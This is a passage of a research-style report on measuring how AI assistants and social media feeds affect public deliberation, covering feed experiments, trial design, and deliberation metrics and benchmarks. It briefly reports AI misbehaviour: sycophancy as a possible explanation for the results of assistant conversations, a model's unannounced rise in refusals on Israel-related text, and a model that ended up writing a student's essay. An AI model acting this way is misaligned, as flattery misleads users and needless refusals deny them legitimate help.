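Trust could also suffer when ordinary members of a community use assistants to write to each other. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a writing tool for online mental health communities, where people in distress get support from others with similar experiences. The tool can draft a reply or suggest changes to one the user has written. Fifteen people tried it on real posts and then gave interviews. They found replies easier to write and felt more confident offering support, which could help people who want to respond but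 don't know what to say.

They also expected a problem that Kim, Gong and colleagues call "authorship spillover". If many members used such a tool, readers might begin to doubt replies that people had written without it. Suppose assistants helped write 20 of the 100 replies in a community, and all 100 are kind and sensible. A reader who can't tell which 20 has some reason to doubt every reply, including the 80 from people who never used the tool.

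Fifteen people who used the tool in a study predicted this, but researchers have not yet observed it in a working community. It may also matter less in politics, because a good argument about rents is useful whoever wrote it. But the stallholder's letter about her mother and her regular customers is partly testimony, so the council has to believe she means it. Researchers could test the prediction by introducing a writing tool in some forums and not others, then checking whether members of the forums with the tool become less trusting of replies written without it.

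## What do experiments on social media teach about measuring effects on a whole system?

Experiments on social media feeds can include a comparison group chosen at random, which the forum studies lacked. Since 2020, several teams have changed what randomly chosen people see on Facebook, Instagram, X or Reddit, then checked whether their politics changed. Most effects were small or undetectable, and researchers still disagree about whether this means feeds matter little to society.

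### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to run experiments around the 2020 US election. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less incivility on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no change in the users' political knowledge, positions on issues or dislike of the other party.

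*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, and their knowledge of the news fell. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that polarization did not change detectably and that only 1.3 percent of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, about 194,000 in all.

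The third experiment tested whether echo chambers polarize people. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which cut such content from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. A related experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for six weeks before the election and found no effects either.

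These null results don't exclude small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations across all eight measures. Their estimate for affective polarization was more precise, and they could have detected a change of 0.019 standard deviations among their participants.

### How far do the null results go?

The published dispute began over the feed that Meta used for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its normal algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the normal feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news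 views fell by about 24 percent during an overlapping period.

If that drop had lasted for the whole experiment, correcting for it would have reduced the gap from 41 percent to about 22. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only on election day, more than a third of the way through. The objection is weaker for polarization. An unusually healthy comparison feed could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed, but nobody has shown that it did.

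Meta's involvement is another concern. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, although he judged the studies rigorous. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

The experiments may also have tested the wrong remedies. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media, but this doesn't show that the usual algorithm is harmless. Three months with a new feed may also be too short to undo the effects of years with the old one. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes a later study whose researchers suspected that earlier exposure to an algorithm has lasting effects, so switching it off changes little. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge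 that they couldn't measure cumulative effects, and that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them.

### Changing what the posts contain

Later experiments selected posts by their content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. A browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The study lasted ten days, including three days before the feeds changed, and 1,256 people completed it.

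People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came one day after the study ended, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

Piccardi's participants also had unusually political feeds. About 32 percent of the posts they saw concerned politics or social issues, while political content made up 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. An algorithm that changes the political part of a feed would therefore change much less of what a typical Facebook user sees.

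### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach. It compared the usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit with five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among research teams.

Several of these rankings aimed to promote bridging content, meaning posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide or are likely to help them get along. People have also proposed scoring assistants on bridging. The table shows what each ranking did and how much it changed affective polarization, in standard deviations.

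| Ranking | What it did | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | −0.011 |
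| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable sources of differing politics | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, normally about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this to two and a half years of the usual rise in American polarization. The reduction in the combined index is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the 1.5-degree change alone is not.

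Only the second and fifth rankings had significant effects of their own. The two that relied on bridging alone had the two smallest effects, so the experiment is better evidence for changing feeds in general than for bridging in particular. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the study was too small to tell the rankings apart.

The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge or empathy for the other party, even from the ranking that added news, but these estimates were less precise. The effect on knowledge could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.07, so it could be larger than the effect they found on polarization. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32.

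The researchers analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension, or 55 percent. They excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. Everyone kept their normal feed for at least two weeks after signing up, so the new rankings can't have caused those removals. The exclusions shouldn't bias the comparison between groups, but they do make the participants less typical of social media users. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the others.

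### Deciding in advance what counts

Researchers who measure enough outcomes can nearly always find one that improved. If a ranking had no effect and they tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level, they would still have a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result.

Preregistration limits this by making researchers publish their outcomes and methods before they see the results. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) listed ten main outcomes and described how to combine survey questions into indices. The team later merged two outcomes and dropped a measure of engagement because of a software fault. Readers can see these changes because the original plan is public.

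But a plan doesn't remove the problem of testing many outcomes. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The finding of worse experiences would meet that threshold, but the polarization result, at roughly 0.02, would not.

Evaluators of an assistant should also register outcomes they hope won't change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, perhaps because people felt lonelier when they saw less of what others were arguing about. If the researchers had measured only civility, they might have judged the intervention a success.

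### How many people does a small effect need?

Suppose researchers want to compare two equal groups, one with a new version of an assistant and one with the old. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent level. The number of people they need in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For a difference of 0.03, n is 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group, which makes nearly 35,000 in total. An effect ten times as large would need only about 175 per group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

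Stray and colleagues needed fewer people for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge because they surveyed the same individuals before and after their feeds changed. People's earlier answers predict much of their later ones, so adjusting for them removes a lot of the noise. If a baseline survey explains half the variation in final answers, researchers need about half as many people. Even so, judging by its margin of error, the experiment had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.027.

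Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person analysed. The team had to contact over 250,000 people and used up most of the available survey panels for several weeks. A small trial of an assistant may therefore find no effect on polarization only because the developer spent too little to detect one.

### What individual trials leave out

All these experiments randomised individuals, so someone with an altered feed still lived among people with ordinary feeds. Politicians and journalists had no reason to change what they posted because a few thousand volunteers saw different feeds.

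*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that an algorithm could affect people's attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of posts, so that users write more of them. The chronological-feed experiment left those rewards in place because it switched only a few people to another feed. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted their rankings, because less polarized users share less polarizing material and creators would adapt. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones. Their expectations are reasonable but weren't tested in their experiment, and creators might instead learn to make divisive posts that sound compassionate.

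Spillovers can be larger than direct effects. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US elections, in which Facebook showed 61 million users messages encouraging them to vote. About 60,000 more people voted because they saw a message, and another 280,000 because a friend had seen one. The researchers could measure the second effect only because they also compared friends of people who got the message with friends of people who didn't.

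A spillover can make a harmful assistant look beneficial in a trial. Suppose a new assistant raises each user's score on a test of local knowledge by 2 points. But as more residents use it, the town's forum empties and everyone loses points, up to 3 each if the whole town uses it. Researchers give the assistant to a random half of the town. Users gain 2 points and lose 1.5, while the others only lose 1.5, so the researchers measure a benefit of 2 points. If the whole town then adopts the assistant, the average score ends up 1 point lower than before anyone used it.

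Suppose users pass on what they learn, so that everyone gains up to 3 points instead. Full adoption would raise the average by 5 points, but the trial would again measure an effect of 2 points.

### Randomising towns

Researchers can capture these effects by randomising whole communities. Suppose a developer has a version of its assistant that presents a wider range of arguments and tells users where to discuss them in public. The developer recruits 80 towns and pairs them by size, local newspaper and past response to council consultations. A coin toss decides which town in each pair gets the new version. Researchers survey 200 randomly chosen residents per town, whether or not they use an assistant, before the change and a year later.

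This costs a lot of statistical power. People in the same town read the same paper and live under the same council, so their answers resemble each other and each extra interview adds less information. If researchers survey m people in each town and a share ρ of the variation in answers lies between towns, they must multiply the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 200 people per town and ρ at 0.02, the multiplier is almost 5. The table uses these values and does not adjust for the baseline survey, though adjusting would reduce its numbers.

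| Average effect on residents (standard deviations) | People per group if researchers randomise individuals | Towns per group if they randomise towns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 434 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 10 |

The 80-town trial could therefore detect an average effect of about 0.10. Recruiting its 16,000 respondents would cost around $680,000 at the rate the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paid, compared with $135,000 for a trial that randomized individuals and could detect the same effect. Recruitment might cost less if volunteers only had to answer a survey and didn't have to install anything. Interviewing more people in each town would help little, since detecting an effect of 0.03 would take about 350 towns per group however many residents took part.

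A town's average also includes people who never use the assistant. If one resident in five uses it and each user changes by 0.10, the average changes by only 0.02, unless spillovers add to it. Detecting a change of 0.02 would take nearly 1,000 towns per group. A town trial is therefore a poor way to detect slight changes in attitudes. It makes more sense for larger changes in what residents produce together, such as the arguments that reach their council.

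Schools would be easier to recruit, and most of a pupil's daily conversations may stay within one school. Facebook's gradual launch across American colleges from 2004 to 2006 roughly followed this design, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence from it that students' mental health got worse. But schools have no planning committees, and pupils are not typical voters. Whole regions would contain more of the media and politics that an assistant might affect, but a country may have only a dozen or two, too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

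Even whole towns aren't isolated from each other. Residents commute, follow national news and read posts from people in the comparison towns, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. National journalists and the companies that train models also won't respond to a change in 40 towns.

The trial would take at least two years, one to prepare and collect baseline data and one to run. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, but a local newspaper could take much longer to lose its readers. The developer would probably update its assistant several times during the trial. It should give both groups the same updates, apart from the feature under test, and keep a public log of changes to avoid a dispute like the one over Facebook's emergency measures. Since the trial would affect residents who never volunteered,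 the towns would have to know about it and be able to refuse.

### Minimal effects, or effects that trials miss?

One view of this research is that the media have minimal effects on people's politics. Nyhan and colleagues suggest this could be because political posts are a small part of most feeds, social media is only one of many sources of information, and changing anybody's mind is difficult, especially during a bitter election campaign. The later experiments partly support this view. Experts designed new rankings to reduce hostility, applied them for months and moved the index by 0.03 standard deviations.

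The opposing view is that trials on individuals understate social media's effects because they hold the rest of society fixed. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that even an experiment as big as Meta's can't change a platform's history or the platform's effect on the people who create content. He objects to assuming by default that something billions of people used for a decade had no effect.

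Munger is right about what the trials can't measure, and the voting experiment shows that spillovers can be nearly five times the direct effect. But those spillovers came from close friends, and nobody knows whether hostility or knowledge spreads the same way. Researchers also can't infer a large effect on society just because a trial would have missed it. Anyone who predicts such an effect should say how it would spread, for example through a local paper losing readers, and what researchers would see if it did.

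The small effects of feeds may not carry over to assistants either. A feed mixes politics with holiday photographs, whereas someone who asks an assistant about the flats has chosen the subject and gets a direct answer. Hackenburg's persuasive chatbots shifted people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points in about nine minutes, although such agreement is probably easier to change than feelings about a party.

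The town trial could test the two views directly if the developer varied how many users got the new version. In some towns it might go to 10 percent of users and in others to 90 percent, chosen at random. Researchers would compare users who still had the old version in the two sets of towns. If these two groups differed, the new version would have affected them through their neighbours, their newspaper or their council.

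## Which measurements could capture an assistant's effect on public deliberation?

A trial across whole towns can show that an assistant changed something, but researchers first have to decide what to measure. They can score the assistant's answers, which is quick and cheap, or they can measure what residents argue, know or think of one another. Only the second approach can show an effect on the public, and it usually requires surveys or a collection of what people wrote.

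### How many arguments are in circulation?

For the epistemic function, an evaluator could count the distinct arguments in a town's debate. But a simple count gives an argument that one person makes as much weight as one that half the town makes. The *effective number* of arguments allows for this. If a share pᵢ of people hold argument i, it is

$$N=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_n^2}$$

Five equally common arguments have an effective number of 5. If nearly everyone makes the same argument, the number falls towards 1. Political scientists count the parties in a parliament in the same way.

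In an example with invented numbers, each resident holds one of five equally sound arguments about the flats. Everyone then asks an assistant, which gives each person one argument. Forty percent adopt the argument they are given, and the rest keep their own.

| Argument | Public before | A's answers | B's answers | Public after A | Public after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 30% | 90% | 40% | 54% | 34% |
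| Parking | 25% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Market trade | 20% | 0% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Traffic | 15% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| Step-free path | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| **Effective number** | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Every answer from either assistant could earn the same grade, yet A reduces the variety of the debate much more. How much more depends on how many residents adopt its arguments. If only 10 percent did, the town's effective number would fall to 4.1 instead of 2.8, even though A's answers would be the same. An evaluator therefore needs both a sample of answers and either a before-and-after survey of residents' main reasons or a collection of their letters.

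The measure can also hide the decline of a rare argument. The step-free path drops from 10 to 6 percent with both assistants, but B looks nearly harmless on this measure. A town with four arguments at 25 percent each would also score 4.0, even though the fifth had disappeared. Evaluators should therefore list the rare arguments separately. They also need to say how similar two arguments must be to count as one, and to check whether arguments are sound, because a popular falsehood can raise the effective number.

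### Do assistants share sources and mistakes?

The same formula can measure how heavily an assistant relies on a few sources. If 70 percent of its citations go to one newspaper and 10 percent to each of three others, the effective number of sources is 1.9. This measure scores the assistant itself and requires only a log of its answers with links. But three websites that reprint the developer's press release count as three sources, and a link doesn't prove that the answer relied on the page. Some concentration is good, since every answer about the closing date should cite the council. The measure also ignores answers that cite nothing specific, such as most of Grok's fact-checks on X.

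Researchers have measured shared mistakes in several ways, and the results are easy to misread. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. Both get 10 of the same questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures agreement among the questions both models got wrong, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 8 out of 30, or 27 percent. Someone who gets a wrong answer from one model and checks it with the other would get the same wrong answer 8 times in 20, or 40 percent of the time. This last figure is probably the most useful for public debate.

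Real models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

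These tests need questions with known answers, so they can't cover whether the town should build the flats. They also score models rather than the people who rely on them. A high rate of shared mistakes isn't always bad. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, and two models that fail together on one question in a hundred may serve a town better than two that fail independently on twenty. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy alongside the correlation in errors.

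### Respectful words and actual respect

The Discourse Quality Index is the standard instrument for measuring the ethical function. Coders read each speech and score how well the speaker justifies a position, shows respect, engages with opposing views and looks for constructive solutions. Most studies cover only a few thousand speeches because coders need training and work slowly, according to *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*. A newer tool, AQuA, automates the scoring with models trained on human coders' scores.

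A given score is hard to interpret. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, point out that researchers have no threshold that separates high quality from low, and they propose comparing other settings with a best-practice case. Assistants make scores even harder to interpret because they can change how people write without changing what they think of each other. If an assistant turns the stallholder's angry sentences into a courteous letter, the town's score goes up, though she may think no better of the young man than before.

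A bridging classifier estimates whether a text will appeal to people on both sides. It is trained on ratings from people who disagree with each other, and can then score an assistant's replies or residents' posts. Vague text can score well because it offends nobody. For example, a reply saying that the town needs both homes and a thriving market might score well without informing anyone. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the two feeds that relied on bridging alone also had the smallest effects on how people felt about the other party.

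A more direct test would be to ask residents to write down their opponents' case without an assistant's help, then ask those opponents whether they recognise it as their own. This takes more work than running a classifier, and some people will write well about a view they despise. But it measures the residents' own understanding rather than the assistant's output.

### Whose views survive, and who gets good answers?

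Researchers can partly measure how well a summary like the planning officer's represents the people whose opinions it covers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on criteria including how well it represented them. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models against each of the opinions summarized.

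To see how well minority views were represented, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, people who said yes got representation scores up to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and these scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs. For groups of opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

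The groups of people found by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person made the unusual argument that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but did not feel part of a minority. Both methods could easily miss the four wheelchair users who cross the car park, because they may think their point is obvious and the software may group it with the complaints about parking. It would be safer to list the distinct points in the seven hundred comments and check how many reach the summary, counting points made by many people separately from those made by only a few.

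That check needs the original comments and some human reading. General-purpose models are poor substitutes for human judges here, since their ratings correlated with people's at below 0.4, and even the specially trained judge reached only about 0.48. The human ratings are also flawed, because people rated summaries of discussions they had not contributed to. A low rating could mean that nobody in the original group shared the rater's view, rather than that the model had left it out. Scores also stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to summarise, far fewer than the officer receives.

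Equality of answer quality is easier to measure, at least in principle. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues had experts score eight free chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, with up to 5 points each for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Average scores were above 4.1 in the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, but no higher than 3.88 in Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. The chatbots gave Romanians a sound outline of their health system but mostly left out the hospital fires and corruption cases behind public distrust.

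The gaps between countries are rough estimates, because each country had its own topics and some graders may have been stricter than others. To compare groups within a town, an evaluator could ask the assistant the same questions in fluent English, weak English and other languages, then check the answers against one list of facts. This would score the assistant's answers, but residents might benefit unequally even from equally good answers, because someone with two jobs has less time to use them.

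### The Deliberative Reason Index

All the measures above could improve while residents still didn't understand why they disagreed. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which is meant to capture that understanding. Before and after a discussion, members of a group privately rate about 20 to 40 statements on an issue and rank policy options, usually fewer than ten.

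For each pair of people i and j, the evaluator calculates two correlations. One, r, shows how similarly they rated the statements, and the other, q, how similarly they ranked the options. Each runs from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for the same pattern. The index depends on the average gap between the two correlations across all n pairs:

$$\mathrm{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i<j}\left|r_{ij}-q_{ij}\right|$$

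The idea is that people who see an issue alike should want similar things, and people who see it differently should differ about as much over what to do. Suppose three residents answer the survey before and after a meeting about the flats (these numbers are invented):

| Pair | r and q before | Gap | r and q after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stallholder and young man | 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 and −0.6 | 0.2 |
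| Stallholder and wheelchair user | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Young man and wheelchair user | 0.3 and 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.0 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the DRI rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The stallholder and the young man disagree about the flats as much as before, but their reasons now explain the disagreement.

A real change of this kind occurred in an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, where the jurors' DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and taking part in a forum added about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, a control group that only answered the survey twice did not improve.

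To evaluate an assistant, researchers could randomly choose which groups receive it, then compare changes in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) between groups with and without it. Scoring the public this way requires two surveys and, for each issue, a new set of statements that fairly covers the local debate.

The index can mislead in at least three ways. People who answer at random can get a respectable score, because two correlations near zero are close to each other. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. Veri proposes giving less credit to weak correlations, which brings the scores close to zero. (The printed formula shrinks the gap for weak correlations, which would raise the score, so users should check the code.)

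Those simulations correlated statements with options across two halves of a group, whereas the original index compares pairs of people. With pairs, the average score for random answers depends on the length of the survey but not on the size of the group. Random answers to 30 statements would score about 0.1 with five options and about 0.4 with ten. Researchers should therefore compare changes on the same survey rather than raw scores from different topics.

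The index also can't show whether people's reasons shaped their choices or the other way round. In the invented example, the stallholder and the young man may have discovered what they care about, or they may have adopted reasons that suited positions they already held. And a survey of statements and options doesn't record who had power in the room or whether anyone listened to the stallholder's story about her mother.

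### What happens when models take the test?

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports how language models did on the DRI when they acted as members of a citizens' assembly. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real assemblies, for two rounds each. There were 1,980 runs with 11 set-ups of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a third of the runs had no discussion, as a baseline. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the simulation software as an open benchmark called DelibSim.

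| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Distance between members' views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The last three figures for models come from runs with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. On AQuA, the models scored almost as well as people. Their gain in DRI was statistically significant overall, but less than a third of the human gain. It was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, although the results for individual topics were not significant after correcting for multiple tests. An evaluator who used only AQuA would have concluded that the models deliberated about as well as people.

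The models' views were also much closer together from the start. This was partly because nine of the 11 set-ups used five copies of one model with its randomness turned off, but even groups that mixed models from different companies had a starting distance of only about 9.5. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent a viewpoint based on real participants' answers, which raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure. The DRI still did not improve, and the agents moved closer on the considerations while their preferences hardly changed. In the human assemblies, agreement on preferences had grown more than agreement on considerations.

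Another benchmark, by Veri and colleagues, tests models one at a time on two abilities. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes these as internal consistency, which means holding a coherent view of the common arguments in a discussion, and reasonableness, which means weighing trade-offs, anticipating counterarguments and justifying conclusions in ways that match human deliberators. According to Flechtner's summary, a related study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 models with 526 people who had taken part in real deliberations. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34. People consistently beat 23 of the models and were about level with the rest.

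Both studies scored models, and neither measured what happens to the people who use them. A model that deliberates badly with copies of itself might still improve the stallholder's next conversation with the young man by giving her a fair account of what he wants, and a model with a perfect score might answer them both so well that neither goes to the meeting. Flechtner's results matter most for proposals to let models stand in for citizens. Flechtner agrees that models people use as tools should be judged by their effect on human reasoning.

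### Comparing an assistant with a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured people. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most discussed policies that earlier polls had covered, and a control group talked about travel.

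Across 65 proposals, the average changes in opinion after the conversations tended to resemble those in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. But opinions became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the conversations. That increase was not clearly larger than the control group's. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations had no detectable effect on it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they didn't test it.

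An evaluator who looked only at average opinion would have missed this difference. The benchmark has other limits. It needs recent polls on the same questions, and it would give a lower score to an assistant that gave people better information than the poll did and so moved them in another direction. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against using it as a training target.

### Following an assistant over time and into groups

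An evaluator can learn more from most of these measures by repeating them. AI Watchman, the monitoring project behind the finding about abortion and GPT-5, tracks refusals over time by asking models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). Overall, the models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, a change OpenAI had not announced. Dai, Lurie and colleagues described the tests as biweekly, but Metaxa and Engler now describe them as weekly.

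A record like this is valuable because nobody can ask last year's assistant a new question. But residents don't usually ask an assistant to repeat Wikipedia, and the tests don't include the memories that shape the answers they get. The project scores models, so it can show when an assistant changed but not whether the public noticed. A weekly test could also track the effective number of arguments and sources on current local questions, such as the flats.

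Group trials look at what people do together. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group one or more of the winners. Members rank these, write criticisms, and then rank revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

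In the original 2024 experiments, people endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave each side. The first statements reflected majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. A trial of a general-purpose assistant could use all three measures.

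High approval can still be misleading, because participants responded to statements and never debated each other directly. Flechtner argues that we therefore can't tell from the results whether they worked through their differences or the machine just found wording they could all accept. Adding the DRI survey before and after would help distinguish between these possibilities. The trials also end long before anyone has to defend the agreed statement to neighbours who weren't there.

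Simulated publics replace the residents with models, so evaluators can test thousands of conversations before a release. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users, with another model judging the results. Experts rated 81 percent of a sample as realistic and agreed with the judge's verdict in about 80 percent of their assessments. Some failures appeared only after several messages, as when a model first asked for a student's ideas and later wrote the whole essay.

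ImpactBench scores how models behave under pressure, but MIT Media Lab says the scores do not directly measure effects on users. Simulating a whole town is even harder. In Flechtner's runs, the agents began with about a third of the human variety and moved slightly apart, while people moved closer together. These differences could hide the harm an evaluator wants to find. If a simulated town starts with 90 percent of its members arguing about rents and 10 percent about parking, assistant A will change nothing and will appear harmless. Before trusting a simulated public, researchers should check that it can reproduce the results of a study with real people. Until then, it is better for finding faults to investigate than for estimating the size of an effect.

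Holdout regions let researchers keep measuring the real public after a launch. The company leaves a few randomly chosen regions on the old version for perhaps a year, while everyone else gets the new one. Researchers compare letters, surveys and council responses between the two sets of regions. This method needs the company's cooperation and shares the weaknesses of other regional trials, which miss small effects and understate those that spread from region to region.

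### Measures to report together

A short list of measures could cover most of what matters in a town like the one with the market, though no single measure covers all three functions.

| Measure | Function | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of arguments, with a list of rare arguments gained or lost | Epistemic | The public |
| How often a second assistant repeats the first one's mistake, with each one's accuracy | Epistemic | The assistants |
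| How many people can state their opponents' case to the opponents' satisfaction | Ethical | The public |
| Change in DRI | Epistemic and ethical | The public |
| Share of common and rare points that survive summarising | Democratic | The assistant |
| Accuracy of answers for the worst-served group | Democratic | The assistant |

Evaluators should also report uptake, since it connects what an assistant says to what the public ends up thinking. Differences between the measures are often the most useful result. For example, if an assistant's answers become more varied but the town's arguments don't, residents may be ignoring the assistant's new arguments.

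If an evaluator combined these measurements into one score, the ranking could depend on how they were weighted. Suppose one version of an assistant gets 90 out of 100 for the range of arguments, 90 for mutual respect and 30 for how well minority points survive, while another gets 70 for each (again, invented numbers). Both average 70. If the evaluator gives the range of arguments double weight, the first version scores 75 and the second 70. If minority points get double weight instead, the first scores 60 and the second 70.

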